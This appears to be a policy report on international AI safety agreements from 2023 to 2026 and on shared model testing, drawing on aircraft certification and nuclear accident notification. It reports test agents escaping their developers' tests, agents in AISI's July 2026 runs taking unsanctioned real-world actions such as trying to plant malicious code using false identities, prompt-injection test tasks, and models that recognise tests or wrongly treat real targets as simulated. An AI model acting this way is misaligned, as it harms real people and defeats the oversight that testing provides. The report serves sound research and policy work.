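Governments could give that consent by treaty, but by December 2026 neither the United States nor China had done so. Since 2023, governments have mostly signed declarations about the most capable AI models. Breaking a declaration may damage the reputation of a state or company, but it is not illegal. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but the only general treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's, which was written mainly to protect human rights.

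### The summits of 2023 to 2025

Only the first of these declarations was signed by both the United States and China. They signed it in November 2023 at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, according to Out-Law News' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The 28 countries there, and the EU, agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and study them together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*. They also declared that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, in the text reproduced by IT-Online. A day later, ten of the countries, the EU and several leading developers planned for government agencies to test new models before and after release, Out-Law News reported. China was not part of that arrangement.

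Twenty-seven countries, including the United States but not China, joined the EU in signing a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The ministers agreed that frontier models could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Leaders at the summit also launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

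Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, signed a separate text in Seoul, the Frontier Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, which is hard to reconcile with that promise, but the commitments gave nobody the authority to object.

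The United States and China reversed positions in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities, which range from closing digital divides to preventing market concentration. Safety appears there only as one of several desirable qualities, and China gave up little by signing.

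### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call that Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026 contains three requests, each addressed to a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
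3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, help states check compliance, and call them together when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability fixed in advance.

The Call's signatories promise nothing specific themselves, although they ask a lot of others. They ask companies, rather than legislatures, for mandatory testing, even though testing is mandatory only if somebody can compel it. The Call is not binding and does not specify any thresholds, as the Hindustan Times (2026) points out. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the signatories do not ask for slower development either.

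Finland's president published a list of 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Press counts of the signatories vary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries, one more than the list, and notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent.

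France does not appear to have signed the Call, although it convened the Security Council meeting on AI two days later and President Emmanuel Macron's declaration in November cited the Call as groundwork. France is not on the Finnish list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported at the time that it had not signed. The Call remains open to other leaders, so France could still join.

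The Call came together quickly. Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of being asked, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The same report says that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use frontier AI rather than host the companies that build it. Agreement is easier for these governments because their own industries have little to lose.

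Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks this approach is a distraction. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He thinks prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

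Spielkamp is right about the time, but his alternative also has gaps. Hacking offences usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company whose test agents escaped, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such tests. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and the Commission, whose president signed the Call, was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

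### The Security Council meeting

The Call's third request, for an international institution, met open opposition within two days. As Security Council president, France convened a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September. At the meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly he would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI (ERR's *Tehisarufirmade juhid hoiatasid ÜRO-d kasvavate ohtude eest*).

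Xinhua reported that the Russian delegate also wanted people to stay in control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. These proposals are closer to the Call, but they don't commit China to any particular institution. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

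Britain had not signed the Call, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made much the same argument. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. He asked for rigorous testing, more insight for governments into what companies are doing, and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. Britain seems open to an agreement but would apparently prefer to pursue it in a forum it leads, since it hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

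The company heads and scientists who addressed the Council made narrower proposals. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

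The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, with or without AI, so the agreement in Amodei's example would be less new than it sounds. It would add something mainly if it required states to control what help companies' models can give to private individuals.

The Council can impose binding duties on states only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes. The United States opposes the institution that the Call describes, so the Council cannot create it. States are more likely to adopt Amodei's and Bengio's proposals because these don't require setting up a regulator. Meanwhile, the United States and China were holding their own talks on AI safety.

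### What the signatories promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, grew out of talks held before the break-in at Hugging Face. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies had met on 17 June during the G7 summit at Évian, in France, and the French presidency described the November meeting as a continuation of those contacts, according to ABC Color. The presidency called the text the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since 16 companies had already signed commitments in Seoul, but governments and companies signed separate texts there and the same one in Paris.

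The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three main commitments. The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They accept that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role. They will also share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. In addition, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

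Developers made a fairly firm commitment to have mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. That should include tests like those the July agents escaped from, though whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests is disputed. But OpenAI could already stop its tests in July; for days, it didn't know it needed to. Real-time monitoring might have alerted it, but developers only "recognize the importance" of such monitoring.

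The phrase "within their control" also matters because two of the signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish models that anyone can download, and neither can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Developers acknowledged the related risk that people remove a model's safeguards, but they did not promise any particular remedy. One way to remove safeguards is abliteration, which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

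Developers also committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices. A developer that already lets in outside testers on its own terms could probably meet this commitment without changing anything. Internally, developers will work on clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, and they recognise that researchers who report problems need protection.

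Policy makers committed to less. They agreed to offer secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report serious risks without retaliation. These could be valuable because employees may know about a problem long before outside testers do. On liability, policy makers only recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The EU left this gap when it withdrew its AI Liability Directive, and the declaration sets no date for filling it.

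The Paris text is weaker than the Call on several points. It contains no requirement to test a model before release, no capability thresholds and no plan for an international institution. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. The text is probably weaker because developers had to sign it, and people accept stricter language when it binds someone else.

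### Six states or nine

The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of these states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero.

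Six states certainly signed, but it is doubtful whether the three that appear only on the Dutch government's list did. The Dutch list came out a day after Canada's, so those three may have signed overnight. Alternatively, someone may have copied the list of participants, since ABC Color reports that the leaders of eight countries joined Macron at the meeting, and those eight plus France are exactly the nine states on the Dutch list. Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list also suggests that it is not simply Canada's list with later signatures added. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* and the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) both give six states, but they rely on Canada's announcement and so do not settle whether the other three signed.

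The governments did not publish identical texts. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version lacks the word "verification". This makes little practical difference, because the word appears only in the introduction and none of the three commitments includes a way for one party to check on another.

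The group is small on either count. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit notes, and neither did xAI or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI had all signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. Of the 20 countries behind the Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are among the Paris signatories. Germany, Spain and the European Commission did not sign, perhaps because they were not at the meeting.

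### Deadlines, sanctions and who decides

The declaration sets no deadlines for its commitments and no penalties for breaking them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither in the French presidency's announcement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Macron was more optimistic, telling Les Echos, "We are creating the beginning of frontier AI regulation". Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) summarises the interview, which was mainly about protecting children.

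The harder problem is who decides how serious a risk is and what to do about it. Suppose a British tester finds that an American developer's new model tries to switch off its own monitoring. Under the declaration, the tester might publish the finding and warn other governments. But the signatories did not settle whether the developer, the British institute or an American agency judges how serious the finding is, and the declaration gives none of them the power to delay the model's release.

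The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home authority is American, and the United States is not a party. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If they do, "strict compliance" will mean something different in each country.

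The promises could still have some effect. Employees, journalists and customers can hold a company to a public commitment, and consumer authorities in some countries, including the United States, can treat a broken public promise as deception. The commitments on shutdown and disclosure are probably specific enough for either purpose, but the commitment to support outside evaluation where appropriate is probably too vague.

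### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU.

Parties to the convention must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to these values, give people a way to complain if an AI system has seriously affected their rights, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. A model that escapes its developer's control falls under the convention only if it endangers one of these values.

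The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other measures. Private companies build almost all frontier models, so the convention's effect on those models would depend largely on which option each state chooses.

The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to a test agent that escapes and copies people's medical records. The case for applying it to the Hugging Face break-in is weaker, because the agents there mostly took companies' code and passwords.

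The convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, too few signatories had ratified it for it to be in force. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current count. A state that has signed but not ratified is only obliged not to undermine the treaty's purpose. Kratsios's remarks at the Security Council make American ratification look unlikely.

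Once the convention is in force, each party must report on its actions to a conference of all the parties, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Each must also have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. The convention provides for no international inspectors, court or fines.

The table leaves out the Évian and Security Council meetings because they were not agreements. "Means of checking" refers to any procedure that lets others find out whether a party has kept its promises.

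| Text | Date | Parties | Main duty | Binding force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study frontier risks together | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | Deepen joint work on severe risks | None | None |
| Frontier Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies | Set risk limits and stop if a model cannot stay within them | None | What companies publish about themselves |
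| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and the EU but not the US or UK | Promote open, inclusive and safe AI | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | None specific to signatories; requests to companies, governments and UN members | None | None yet; UN members to explore an institution |
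| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Six or nine states, nine or ten companies | Common evaluation framework, disclosure, means of shutdown, channels for whistleblowers | None | Published evaluation results; outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify, once in force; not in force at the end of 2025 | Reports to a conference of the parties; national oversight bodies |

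## Shared testing before release, and the example of aircraft certification

Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies at Évian on 17 June 2026, "We test planes before flying them." CNA's *In US, EU mutual interest for Europe to use best AI models* reports her saying that the United States and the EU lead the world in aviation safety and could also lead in AI. She also wanted independent bodies to assess models before they go on sale, according to the Greek site Infocom. In November the Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which is still far from aviation's system of certification.

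Aircraft certification is a useful comparison because aviation has faced a similar problem. An aircraft built in one country flies in dozens of others, and few of them would have the resources to examine every design from scratch.

### How states accept one another's aircraft

Aviation's system goes back to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in 1944. The Convention now has 193 parties. It leaves certification to national authorities but requires each state to accept the others' certificates of airworthiness, as long as they were issued under requirements that meet common minimum standards. Accepting another state's test or certificate as one's own is called mutual recognition. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the minimum standards, and a state whose rules differ from them must notify ICAO.

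An airliner needs two approvals. The authority in the manufacturer's home country approves the design. For Boeing, this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The country where an airline registers the aircraft then certifies that the individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. The Chicago Convention requires other member countries to recognize the second approval but not the first. For designs, countries rely largely on separate agreements, such as the one between the United States and the EU, under which each side accepts much of the other's work and chooses what to check again.

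Recognition is risky if some authorities do their job badly, so ICAO has audited the authorities since 1999. Its auditors examine a state's laws, inspectors and procedures, from pilot licensing to accident investigation. ICAO cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, but it publishes serious concerns and other states act on them. It published one about Thailand in June 2015. That December, American regulators barred Thai airlines from adding flights to the United States. ICAO withdrew its warning only in October 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its international airlines under stricter rules.

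### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. American law let the agency delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor received a false reading and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

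Boeing had made this software considerably more powerful during development. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about the software to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The agency had received information about the changes in fragments.

Under mutual recognition, European and other authorities had accepted the American approval, and so repeated its mistake. But they had kept the power to ground the aircraft, and they used it before the FAA did. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had at first defended the aircraft, grounded it on 13 March. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, but the EU's agency waited until January 2021, after its own test flights. The EU's agency and Canada also insisted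 that pilots have a way to silence a false stall warning.

This case offers two lessons for AI. Delegating checks to the manufacturer is dangerous when the authority no longer understands the product well enough to notice what those checks missed. A state that accepts foreign certificates still needs some of its own experts, because without them it has no basis for disagreeing with the home authority.

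### Who tests AI models, and on what terms

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release, in memoranda that are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In August 2026, the White House added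 a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Japan's institute mostly publishes guidance on testing and cannot demand a model either. Of the four, only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to hand over a model for evaluation. None of them issues anything like a type certificate, the FAA approval Boeing needs before it can sell an airliner. A developer can release a model without waiting for AISI's opinion.

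These bodies cooperate through the network launched at the Seoul summit, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes how the network dropped "safety" from its name to focus on measurement methods. The American centre said in February that it would use the network to promote sound measurement and "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST (2026)).

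The Network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and record what happened. It is therefore closer to a manual for laboratories than to aviation's minimum standards, which an aircraft either meets or fails. The members intend to work on agents next.

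### What the joint exercises on agents found

The Network had already tried joint testing of agents. It published the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), stresses that the purpose was more to improve the tests than to rank the models.

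Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers gave two agents 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contains a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not affect anyone outside the test. Native speakers judged each record, and two other AI models judged it separately.

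The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations instead of agents, the best results had reached 99%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counts incompetence as well as dangerous behavior as failure. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused to help, and failed some harmless tasks if it could not operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution.

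Canada's team found a worrying example of this in Farsi. The agents often started harmful tasks but only partly finished them because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

Small differences in these results mean little. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, and the organisers ran each combination of model and language only once. The two AI judges were not accurate enough to replace people. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 15% to 36% of cases and the other's in 23% to 41%, usually because the AI judge was more lenient.

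Britain led the second part, on hacking, and Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran tests. They gave two openly available models 119 security puzzles from two collections, with ten attempts at each in the basic set-up, and then varied the settings. Doubling the agents' text allowance made almost no difference. For about half the puzzles in the easier collection, the ten attempts included both successes and failures, so a single attempt would often have been misleading.

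Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues think more capable models could have worked around many of these faults, but a government that relied on the raw scores would have underestimated both models.

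### The American block on British testing

Joint testing depends on access to the models, and in 2026 that access became a matter of American policy. A week before von der Leyen spoke at Évian, Anthropic switched off its most advanced models for everyone because the US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreigners.

The restrictions began to affect testers on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. AISI had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 22 September, both companies launched more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked them to withhold these from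 AISI until American authorities had tested them, and quoted a US official who called this standing policy for every new frontier model.

The US government reversed course within weeks. Rozen relayed the news on 11 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed it the next day. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country that depends on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

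His caution is justified, since Britain obtained the access by persuasion and could lose it if the companies changed their minds. European aviation inspectors are in a stronger position because they could keep an aircraft out of European airspace if Boeing refused to let them examine it. AISI has no comparable power over a model. Stationing evaluators inside companies might make access more reliable, but a government could still exclude foreigners from the job.

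### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's tests went wrong in the same month as OpenAI's. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The institute had left the internet connected and arranged for the developers' filters against cyber misuse to be switched off, to see the most the models could do.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to try to persuade the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

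The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when a general security alarm alerted staff, who stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits that it had no dedicated live monitoring of the test and was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error. An independent government tester can evidently make some of the same mistakes as a developer, but AISI noticed the problem faster than OpenAI had and published the results.

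The results are informative about Anthropic's Mythos 5 but much less so about the other models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, included unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this set-up would probably lie between 11% and 35%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs.

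The other five models behaved properly, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs still has a 7.5% chance of behaving properly in all nine.

### How many runs a test needs

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something dangerous with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

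$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n$$

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 122 runs miss it with probability $0.999^{122}$, or about 88%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

runs. A convenient approximation is $3/p$. The table gives the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once.

| How often it occurs | One institute, 122 runs | Ten institutes, 1,220 runs in total | 2,995 runs |
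|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 runs | 71% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 11% | 70% | 95% |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 1% | 11% | 26% |

An agent that does the dangerous thing once in every 1,000 runs would do it about 1,000 times a day if customers ran it a million times a day.

Pooling helps here mainly because countries can divide the work of reading the test records, which matters most for small institutes. At half an hour each, 3,000 records would take 1,500 hours, most of a person's working year, and the joint hacking exercise showed that AI judges cannot yet be trusted to do it alone. By contrast, a single well-funded institute could pay for the runs themselves. The exercise allowed most attempts 2.5 million tokens, so at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 3,000 such runs would cost at most $75,000.

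The larger gain comes from having institutes design their own tests. They are then unlikely to all make the same mistake, as they would if they copied one faulty test. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the joint exercise, and native speakers caught problems that an English-only test would have missed. But results from very different tests cannot simply be added together. A behaviour that is common in one set-up and absent from another has no single rate, so the institutes need to run some identical tests as well as their own.

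Sharing a test with more countries also makes its questions more likely to leak. A test loses much of its value once its questions have appeared in a model's training data, which is why Scale AI, the American centre's partner, keeps its new set of 600 chemistry questions away from models, according to FedScoop. Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but keeping dangerous details secret (AISI).

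### Models that notice the test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Aircraft engineers can take this for granted because a wing bends in the test rig as it would under the same load in the air. But some AI agents recognise that their surroundings are artificial. In the English part of the joint exercise, the annotators counted at least two such cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller. In some of these cases, the agent carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in real life.

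Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves well in those. A bad behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs in ordinary use would appear only once in 10,000 test runs, so a tester would need about 30,000 runs instead of 3,000 to have a good chance of seeing it. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the behaviour, however many countries took part.

The error can also run the other way, if a model misbehaves in a test because it believes no real people are affected. AISI's researchers examined this possibility in replicas of the July test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm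 real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation is dangerous.

### Models that change after release

Aviation authorities approve significant changes to a design as well as the original. This establishes who has to check what, but it did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had approved the MAX as a change to a design it first certified in 1967.

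AI models change faster than aircraft. Developers update them, and customers connect them to new tools or different scaffolds, which can give an agent abilities it lacked in the test. The Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as the underlying models, but they have not settled how (AISI). Until they do, a government that accepts a foreign result at least needs to know which version the foreign institute tested, and with which tools and safeguards. AISI's July runs, for example, used configurations that no customer could buy, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what the products on sale can do.

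Governments could agree that certain changes to a system, such as further training or access to a new kind of tool, require a new test. They would still have to decide how large a change must be to require one.

### No agreed pass mark

Under American and European aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could prove this through test flights, because by the $3/p$ rule it would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. For software, they rely on strict rules on how companies develop it. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI model, whose behaviour comes from billions of parameters.

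Testers therefore depend on samples of behaviour, and they have no agreed limit to compare the samples with. The joint exercise reported a pass rate of 46% but had no rule for deciding what rate was acceptable. Its annotators sometimes could not agree on what counted as unsafe, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk.

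Full mutual recognition will have to wait for such a limit, because governments can't recognise one another's certificates until someone has decided what a model must do to earn one. They could still accept one another's measurements. If AISI reported that a version of a model misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs under stated conditions, another government could apply its own limit to that figure without repeating the tests. Governments that disagree about acceptable risk could cooperate in this way now, provided that the developer's home government allows the testers access.

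## Reporting serious incidents across borders, and the example of nuclear accidents

Testing before release will miss some dangers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly once a model is in use, so governments also need to hear quickly when something goes wrong in another country. Nuclear energy has had a treaty on reporting accidents across borders since 1986, because the Soviet Union had kept quiet about Chernobyl.

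### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes and worked out that it had come from outside the plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident in a few sentences that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

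Other countries could have used those days to hand out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid best if people take them before radioactive iodine arrives or within hours of it, and to tell farmers to keep cows off contaminated grass. Poland, which had also learned of the fallout from its own instruments, began giving iodine to children on 29 April.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and entered into force a month later. The duty to report falls on the state responsible for the reactor, not on the company that runs it. If radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, the state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected. The state reports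 the time, place and nature of the accident, then follows up with the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and any protective measures. The IAEA passes the warning on. Each party names a contact point available around the clock, and a state may mark information as confidential. The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

Governments also rate nuclear events on a seven-level scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. A state rates its own events by the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and the failure of backup protections. Because of the last criterion, an event that hurt nobody can still receive a rating.

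Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event is, but the rating does not determine whether a state must warn others. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 shows why the two should stay separate. Japan provisionally rated it at level 4, raised the rating to 5 a week later, and settled on 7 only on 12 April. France's regulator had publicly put it at 6 in mid-March. If the duty to warn had depended on the final rating, neighbouring states would have waited a month for a warning.

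The Convention works less well when a state denies that anything happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members about the source, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant, but Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. The Convention also lets the state where an accident happens, which has the most reason to stay silent, decide whether the release is serious enough to report. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the Convention did not apply even if the ruthenium was Russian.

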